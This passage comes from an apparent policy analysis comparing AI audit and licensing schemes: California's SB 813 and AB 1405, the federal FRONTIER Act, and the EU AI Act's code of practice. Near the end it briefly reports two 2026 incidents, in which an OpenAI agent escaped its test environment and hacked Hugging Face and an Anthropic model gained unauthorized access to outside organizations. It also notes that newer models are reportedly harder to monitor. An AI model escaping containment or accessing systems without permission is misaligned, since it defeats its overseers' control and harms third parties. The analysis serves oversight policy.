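An applicant has to show its qualifications and list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency must consider at least four things:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable measures for doing so;
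- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise;
- whether it can identify and manage conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or dismissing an IVO. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The two grounds from 2025 that concerned results are gone. If an IVO passes a model that later causes a disaster, the agency can presumably treat this as evidence of incompetence, but the disaster is no longer a ground in itself. Designations also no longer expire after three years, so an IVO does not have to prove its competence again unless the agency's procedures require it.

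An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. An August draft defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. The final law forbids only operational and management dependence, and addresses financial ties through the payment rule and a general duty to keep financial relationships from affecting the IVO's judgment. The payment rule prohibits a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable IVO the following year, and the record of other industries suggests that this matters.

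The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards and develop its procedures and criteria, and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. The working groups must now include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In 2025 the business groups had complained that the bill shut industry out. Consumer, labor and civil society groups are not guaranteed a place, but the agency should consult them "as appropriate".

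An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarizes its standards and methods, and describes relevant changes to its governance or funding and any changes to the information in its application. An IVO can therefore satisfy the reporting rule without disclosing anything it has learned about AI systems. An MRO would have had to report much more, including the combined results of its assessments, the risks it had observed, and whether developers had made the corrections it prescribed. An IVO may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information, and keep the full text for five years.

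The law states that it does not make anyone liable merely for failing to meet a standard, or require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing, deploying or operating AI in California. It also states that publishing criteria does not mean the state endorses an AI system. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", but neither bill Newsom signed that day requires a developer to have an audit. Illinois's law, signed in July, does require the largest developers to have one.

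### The companion law on auditors

The other bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, passed the Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it that August, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites a Government Operations Agency estimate that running the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The bill was revived in 2026 as a partner to SB 813.

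The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Both laws define this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A typical audit might involve California's SB 53, which makes large developers write, publish and comply with their own frontier AI frameworks. The auditor could check whether a developer had the staff, records and procedures to do what it promised in its framework.

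The definition changed during the last weeks of drafting. An earlier August version of SB 813 covered audits of whether a system met the minimum safety, reliability and security requirements needed to comply with state law. Under the final wording, auditors assess the company's controls. Good controls probably make a dangerous model less likely, but checking them is different from testing the model.

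AB 1405 has stricter rules on conduct than SB 813. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during an audit. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the matter being audited. The 2025 version would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a client, but that rule was removed. Audits must follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist. The auditor's report goes to the client and must list any deficiencies, suggest remedies where appropriate, and state what the auditor could not examine. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these rules by following their profession's standards.

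Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Complaints about accountants go to the state's Board of Accountancy instead.

The two laws create two levels of approval under one agency. Auditors must register before doing covered audits, whereas IVO status is an optional mark of expertise in assessing risk. SB 813 defines an IVO as an auditor that conducts covered audits, but also provides that an IVO does not have to audit compliance with state law in order to register. An IVO that only tested models for dangerous abilities would apparently be doing no covered audits and so might not need to register under AB 1405, an ambiguity the agency will have to resolve.

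### A patient's lawsuit

To see what developers lost when the presumption disappeared, suppose a clinic uses an AI system to recommend drug doses. The developer passes an outside check in March, but in June the system recommends a dose that is safe for most people and injures a patient with kidney disease. The patient sues for negligence and has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

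Suppose also that the patient's lawyer obtains an email from April. In it, an engineer warned that the system ignored kidney disease, and a manager put off the fix until the fall. Under the March 2025 text, the developer would still win, because the email shows carelessness but no intent to hurt anyone. The clinic would be protected too.

Under the May 2025 text, the judge would begin by presuming that the certified developer had taken reasonable care. The email would almost certainly rebut that presumption, and the case would then proceed much like any other negligence suit. The clinic would have no presumption in its favor.

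Without the email, the patient might have only an expert witness who believes a careful developer would have tested the system on kidney patients. A judge who accepted this testimony as contrary evidence would set the presumption aside. The presumption would then stop only suits that were likely to fail anyway, since the patient has to prove carelessness with or without it. A judge who required direct evidence of what went wrong inside the company might instead end the suit before trial. The bill left the courts to decide what evidence was enough, so developers could not have known in advance how much protection their certificates would give them.

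The signed law does not provide for a certificate. If the developer hired an IVO in March, its audit "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant to the lawsuit but not conclusive. The developer can tell the jury about the audit, and the jury weighs it against the email or the expert's testimony. The patient's lawyer can reply that the audit covered the company's procedures and did not test any doses.

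The audit could even help the patient's case. From 2029, the report on a covered audit must list the deficiencies the auditor found. If that list included the missing tests on kidney patients and the developer did nothing about them, the patient's lawyer would want to show it to the jury. A developer that suspects it has problems may therefore prefer not to be audited.

This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys asked for in 2025, and it is fairer to injured people than either earlier version. But it gives developers little reason to join. In the earlier example of a voluntary market, protection worth $10 million a year led a developer to pay a lenient body $4 million. If an audit that counts only as evidence is worth $2 million, the developer hires nobody, because even the lenient body charges more than that. Any reward of this kind involves the same trade-off, because protection is worth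 more to developers when it makes injured people's claims harder to win.

### Who writes the standard now

| | May 2025 | July 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The Attorney General, by deciding whether a plan keeps risk acceptable | The legislature and the commission | Existing state law; SB 813 adds no goal |
| Who writes the standard? | Each MRO | The commission | Each IVO proposes its own methods, and the agency identifies existing standards |
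| Who checks? | The same MRO | Auditors and IVOs | IVOs, if someone hires them |
| Who pays? | Probably developers, through certification | Not specified | Developers may pay, at market rates |
| Who can punish a developer? | The MRO, by withdrawing a certificate and the presumption with it | Nobody under the bill | Nobody under SB 813 |
| Who can dismiss the expert body? | The Attorney General | The agency | The agency |

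Under the signed law, private experts choose how to assess AI systems, as in the original model, but they don't write standards that developers must meet. In the pathogen example, an IVO's application could list the test with two groups of novices. The agency would decide whether the applicant seemed competent to run such a test, but nobody would have decided that an AI model ought to pass it, or by what margin.

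The phrase "a standard identified under this chapter" could let the agency go further and approve standards for testing models. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, and the working groups must help identify standards. If the agency published a list of approved testing standards, an audit that followed one would clearly count as relevant in court. If it published only criteria for approving IVOs, lawyers could dispute whether an IVO's own method was an "identified" standard. A judge might still admit the audit under the ordinary rules of evidence, but the agency's reading of the phrase will determine how large a role standards play under the law.

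The public agency can still dismiss the experts, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. The penalty is mild, because an auditor that loses its IVO status can keep selling audits as long as it stays on the AB 1405 registry. The experts have less power over developers than the 2025 bill would have given them, because an IVO that discovers a dangerous model has no certificate to withdraw. Neither law requires the IVO to tell the state about the model.

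There is a reasonable case for starting this way. In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed AB 1405, arguing in part that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct. The Assembly committee's staff concluded that this gap was the main obstacle to compulsory audits. Legislators had removed audit requirements from several AI bills, including SB 53, and by July 2026 California had enacted no such requirement. The two laws should give the state approved auditors by about 2029. A later law could then require developers to use them, as the federal FRONTIER Act would.

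## The FRONTIER Act: compulsory checks by federally licensed organizations

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest AI developers to hire expert assessors licensed by a federal official. California will also approve expert assessors, but nobody will have to hire them.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), the sponsors wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing it formally. Besides frontier AI, the draft covered school lessons, fraud, job statistics and liquid cooling. It would also have written into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation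 (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft came out just after Illinois's frontier AI bill passed and the White House issued an executive order on AI security.

According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the sponsors took out the part on frontier AI seven weeks later and rewrote it as a separate bill. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Trahan among its five original cosponsors.

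In the draft, a single licensed IVO would both audit a developer's compliance and judge whether its safety measures were good enough. The July bill has two separate checks, and only the second requires a licensed body. The bill also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system, and lets the Secretary of Commerce halt a model in an emergency, which the draft did not provide for. It drops the draft's section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, while the bill overrides a narrower set of state laws with no end date.

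### Three sizes of developer

The bill covers companies that have trained a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their duties increase with their revenue and AI spending, both counted over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
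| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Under Secretary |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The June draft classified frontier developers by revenue alone, counting those that took in more than $500 million in a year as large. Under the July bill, a company with that much revenue would stay in the bottom tier if it had spent only $800 million on AI in three years.

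A large developer's annual audit is an ordinary compliance check. The auditor doesn't need a license, but must have relevant competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor compares what the developer did with what it promised in its own framework, and examines whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

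In the pathogen example, a developer might promise in its framework to withhold any model that improves novices' laboratory results by more than 30%. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test and kept to the limit, but would not have to judge whether 30% was sensible. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could rule out the worst of them, but each developer identifies its own risk thresholds. The IVO judges whether those thresholds and safeguards are adequate, and only very large developers have to hire one.

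### Getting and losing a license

An applicant for an IVO license sends the Under Secretary a plan that lists the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The plan also explains how the applicant would prescribe corrections, check that developers made them, and keep up with the technology. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation.

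This is a far harder judgment than California's agency has to make. For help, the Under Secretary must set up procedures for forming expert panels on particular catastrophic risks. These panels would advise on granting and revoking licenses. Hadfield and Clark's proposal for licensed red-teaming companies included a similar expert group.

The bill leaves the Under Secretary to define independence mostly through regulations. These must require IVOs to disclose their funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. But an IVO's income will probably come from the few developers that have to hire one, and the regulations would have to keep it independent of the industry despite that. The bill bans fees that depend on results in its section on ordinary audits but not in its section on IVOs, so the Under Secretary would have to add the ban for IVOs.

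The Under Secretary must revoke a license after finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- it has lost its independence from the industry;
- models it verified have failed to reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed in its other duties under the bill.

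Most of these grounds also appeared in California's March 2025 text. The fourth and fifth, which concern the quality of the IVO's work, resemble the two that California later dropped.

An IVO can defend itself against the fourth and keep its license by showing that it identified the problem in a report, recommended adequate corrections, and did nothing wrong itself, so that the failure came from the developer's refusal to act. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems in writing. The threat of revocation works much like the vigilant payment in Bova and colleagues' model and has the same weakness, because someone in government has to discover what the IVO missed. The threat may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every flaw they can think of, however trivial.

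The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The bill does not bar a different IVO from doing it, and a few surprise reassessments might deter lax work better than the remote prospect of revocation. They would also help keep developers from shopping for a lenient assessor, since the bill does not stop them from switching IVOs.

Unlike California's original scheme, the FRONTIER Act protects IVOs, not developers, from lawsuits. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, because a small organization facing claims for billions of dollars might refuse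 the work or be unable to get insurance. But a merely careless IVO would risk losing only its license, and section 5, which governs IVOs, contains no fines.

The duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. Licensing regulations are due within 180 days of enactment, but the first license has no deadline, so a slow or reluctant administration could postpone the system by licensing nobody. A single license is also enough to start the one-year period. If several very large developers then depended on one IVO, the Under Secretary could hardly revoke its license. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can handle and how independent they are.

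### What happens after a bad report

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models it uses only internally. The developer can impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In its report, the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access.

The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft that the government never sees. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary along with a redacted copy of the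 report. If the IVO later learns something that invalidates its conclusions, it has seven days to send a supplemental report.

A developer that hires no IVO, refuses access, misses these deadlines or misrepresents the facts risks a fine of up to $1 million a day per violation. The US Attorney General can sue to collect it, and so can state attorneys general who have opted in to receive the reports.

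However, Section 5 contains no fine for leaving the risk above the acceptable level and no order to make the IVO's corrections. A developer could apparently reply on time that it intends to do very little, publish the IVO's unfavorable opinion and continue as before. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might close this gap. But these are part of the rules for licensing IVOs, so a developer could argue that they don't apply to it. Until someone settled the question, the main pressure would come from publicity and from lawsuits that used the report as evidence.

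The exception is an emergency, in which an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk and must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, renewable for periods of up to 90 days. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can challenge a final order in court. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones can bring up to ten years in prison. The bill also bars every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on these grounds by any other route.

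How much of the gap this fills depends on how the Secretary interprets "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. The Secretary could argue that a badly protected model already on the market is a present risk, or could wait for signs of an actual attack.

| | Annual compliance audit | IVO assessment |
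|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The developer, above federal minimums | Congress: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Who writes the standard? | The developer, in its framework | Each IVO, in a plan the Under Secretary approves |
| Who checks? | An unlicensed auditor the developer chooses | A licensed IVO the developer chooses |
| Who pays? | The developer | Probably the developer; regulations will govern funding |
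| Who can punish the developer? | Federal and state attorneys general, through the courts | The same, for breaking procedure; the Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| Who can dismiss the checker? | Only the developer | The Under Secretary, by revoking its license |

### Do the benefits outweigh the catastrophe?

Everything an IVO does depends on the definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A developer achieves these levels if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have materially contributed to the incident by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

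To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits over its working life. The only catastrophe it considers is an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. It values each life at $10 million, so the harm would be $10 trillion.

| Assumed chance that the model contributes to the pandemic | Expected harm | Benefits minus expected harm | Verdict |
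|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $5 billion | $15 billion | Acceptable |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 billion | Acceptable |
| 0.5% | $50 billion | −$30 billion | Unacceptable |
| 1% | $100 billion | −$80 billion | Unacceptable |

The verdict changes at 0.2%. Two competent experts could easily disagree about whether the probability is above or below that, because there is no record of such pandemics from which to calculate a frequency. The laboratory test with novices would help, but to turn its result into a probability, the IVO would have to guess how many people want to start a pandemic, how many of them have a laboratory, and what else might stop them.

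The forecast of benefits matters just as much. If the IVO expected $60 billion instead of $20 billion, the threshold would rise to 0.6%, and a model with a 0.5% chance of contributing to a million deaths would pass with no further safeguards. The bill therefore allows more useful models to be more dangerous. That is defensible, since people accept risks from cars that they would not accept from fireworks. But the developer will probably supply the forecast, because it knows its product best, and the bill does not say whose benefits count, so the forecast might include the developer's own profits.

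It is also unclear what the benefits should be compared with. If a rival's model already does nearly everything the new one can, the new one might add only $2 billion in benefits, and the line would fall to 0.02%. The bill is clearer about what to compare the risks with. A developer can disregard dangerous information that is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another foundation model, such as a competitor's.

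Another weakness of the test is that it doesn't require cheap safeguards once a model's benefits outweigh its risks. At a 0.1% chance, the invented model passes, with $10 billion of expected harm against $20 billion of benefits. A filter that cost $100 million and cut the chance to 0.02% would remove $8 billion of that expected harm. Almost anyone would call that a bargain, but the developer wouldn't have to install the filter to meet the definition. In a negligence suit, the court would consider the more useful question of whether a reasonably careful developer would have installed it. The Under Secretary could perhaps require such precautions through the minimum rules for frameworks.

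Congress would therefore supply a formula for acceptable risk, but whoever chose the numbers would determine the actual level. The IVO would initially choose the probability, and might use its client's forecast of benefits. The Under Secretary could take back much of the decision by setting minimum requirements for assessments. A rule could fix the value of a life, require IVOs to use the upper end of a range of probabilities, or list the benefits that count. Without such rules, developers would have good reason to look for an optimistic IVO. An IVO that put the probability at 0.1% would approve the model, while one that put it at 0.5% would not, even if both had followed their plans exactly.

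### A threshold that can only go up

The whole system applies only to models above 10^26 operations. That figure may already be too high.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training. Some had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high. If Kaplan counted operations as the bill does, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, most of the models a leading developer released that year would not be frontier models under the bill.

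Anthropic might still be covered by the Act, since a company that has ever trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and the higher tiers depend on money. But its duties to publish a framework, release reports with new models and report incidents would cover only its frontier models, as would emergency orders. The Secretary could not suspend a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it was, unless it derived from a model already under an order.

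The Under Secretary can raise the threshold, but only Congress can lower it. This conflicts with the bill's requirement that the Under Secretary choose the level that best captures dangerous models and leaves out harmless ones, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If developers needed a third as much computing each year as the year before, an ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 2 × 10^25 in 2028.

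A limit on the agency's power assures small companies and universities that an official won't gradually extend the system to them. Ball wanted a commission with few powers for a similar reason. But the financial tests for the upper two tiers already protect small developers from the expensive duties. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold only for large and very large developers, without affecting smaller ones.

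### What happens to state laws

The June draft's three-year suspension covered state laws on developing AI but not those on using or deploying it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites one law the draft would have suspended, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

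The July bill expressly targets those three laws. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States keep their laws protecting minors, their rules for those who use or deploy AI, and their general laws, which would include ordinary negligence law. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because the bill covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk.

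A state could argue that a law passed before the federal one imposes nothing "new". But the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, names three that had already passed: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

SB 315 is the closest of the three to the federal bill. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's audits would be due a year after enactment. If the president signed it in July 2027, Illinois could not enforce its 2028 audits, and the first federal audits would be due in July 2028. A delay of a few months would not matter much if the federal audits were at least as good, and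 very large developers would eventually be checked by an IVO as well.

A more serious gap would open as soon as the bill became law, because section 9, on state laws, has no delayed start. California would have to stop enforcing its rules on published frameworks immediately. Developers would have a year to publish the frameworks required under federal law, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. During those months, frontier developers might have fewer legal duties than before. Adding a sentence to delay section 9 would prevent this.

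California's new approval of IVOs would probably continue, because it imposes no duty on developers. The IVOs would have less to audit, though, because California could no longer enforce SB 53's rules on frameworks.

### Who wants it

House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, called it the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI but thought Congress should not pass it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

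The July bill went some way toward both by preempting fewer state laws and adding emergency orders, but its preemption is permanent. That makes a later correction harder, because Congress would have to pass a new law to restore the states' authority, whereas a three-year suspension would have expired unless Congress renewed it.

In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders about AI legislation in general (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition asked for safety standards set by government rather than AI companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act satisfies the request for audits. It partly satisfies the request for government standards, since the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements but developers choose their own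 thresholds. It does not satisfy the third request, because states could not exceed its requirements in the areas it covers.

The sponsors argue that a single national standard would spare developers a patchwork of state rules. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" and protect Americans from catastrophic risk. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, adds that not every developer needs the same regulation. Trahan's office replies that the bill overrides state laws only in the areas it regulates. That addresses the complaint about duplication, since a second audit of the same framework would add little, but not the worry that the federal check might be weak or late. If the Under Secretary licensed no IVOs, the states would still have lost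 their power to require that kind of verification.

OpenAI and Anthropic support the Illinois bill, so they do not oppose compulsory outside audits in principle. But their support does not show much about whether they would want Congress to override it. The FRONTIER Act also would not guarantee the compulsory model testing that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for in June. An IVO could include such tests in its plan, and the Under Secretary could require them, but the bill itself requires only an assessment of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards.

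House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, another bipartisan group, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

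They would do so in a different Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trahan may find it easier to get a hearing for the licensing system than for the permanent override of state laws, given how quickly House Democrats rejected a temporary one.

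## The European Union: expert-written codes and standards under the AI Act

The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act of August 2024, and outside experts have written much of its detail. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, EU officials picked a small group of independent experts to write a code of practice. For high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software and medical devices, the EU asked private standards bodies to write technical standards, as it has done for toys and machinery since the 1980s.

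### How the experts wrote the code

The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with systemic risk. It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but the Act gives little detail on how to do any of this.

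The AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, was responsible for organizing a more detailed code. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) invited people to take part in a nine-month process. At the end, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would assess whether the code was adequate.

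The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the criteria as expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests", along with a balance of genders and regions. Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the Californian letter, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

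Hundreds of people from industry, academia and civil society commented on the drafts. The European Commission divided them into four working groups, which met online in each of three drafting rounds. Participants could speak at the meetings or send written comments within two weeks. The chairs decided what to change and did not need a vote or consensus. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaign groups complained that this gave the companies better access than anyone else. The rule on financial interests kept the companies from writing the code, but they could still have more influence than other participants on the people who wrote it.

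Under the Act, the code was due by May 2, 2025. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out on July 10, ten weeks late. The European Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate, according to the Commission's introductory page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If they had rejected it, the Act would have let the Commission write binding rules itself. The experts worked under a public authority that chose them and could refuse their work, which is close to what the Californian letter asked for.

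### What the safety chapter asks of developers

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk and requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

In the pathogen example, the developer would first write a framework that divides the danger into tiers. The lowest tier might cover a model that explains textbook biology, and the highest a model that lets a novice complete the whole laboratory procedure. The developer decides which tier is acceptable and explains why. It then tests the model, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and tests again. By the time it releases the model, it must normally give the AI Office a report of the test results and its reasons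 for going ahead. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The developer must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. The second exception is reasonable while few such evaluators exist, but it gives developers little reason to help the market grow. The developer chooses the evaluators, and nobody licenses them.

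A developer has two days to make a first incident report about a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, and ten days for a death.

The chapter goes further than the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, because the AI Office can question the developer's thresholds as well as whether the developer kept to them. The experts who wrote the code specified what a developer has to consider, measure and report, but they too let the developer first decide how much risk is acceptable.

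### Who signed, and what they got

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signers of the code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* says that companies that sign the code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance some other way. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information, and under the Act it must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine.

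These rewards are modest compared with the protection from lawsuits in California's original SB 813. Yet most of the relevant developers signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They probably signed because they had to comply with the Act anyway and the code saved them trouble. Californian developers had no such duty. The signatures are decent evidence that a voluntary standard can attract companies without shielding them from lawsuits, provided that a compulsory law backs it.

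### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules only on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now demand information and access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance, the Commission says in its questions and answers on the code.

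The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its powers only if these don't work. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that some makers of the most advanced models were asked how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies were asked about copyright.

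Two incidents from the summer have since become the main test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

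By December 6 the Commission had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Enforcement is legally difficult because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Officials might argue that the developers failed to assess the risks of their internal work, but lawyers doubt that the Act covers internal work. The code can't settle the matter because it is voluntary and can't give the Commission powers beyond those in the Act.

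The Office is also small. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety. In June the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise it (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission says most of them work in academia. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, under rules that took effect on August 10 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

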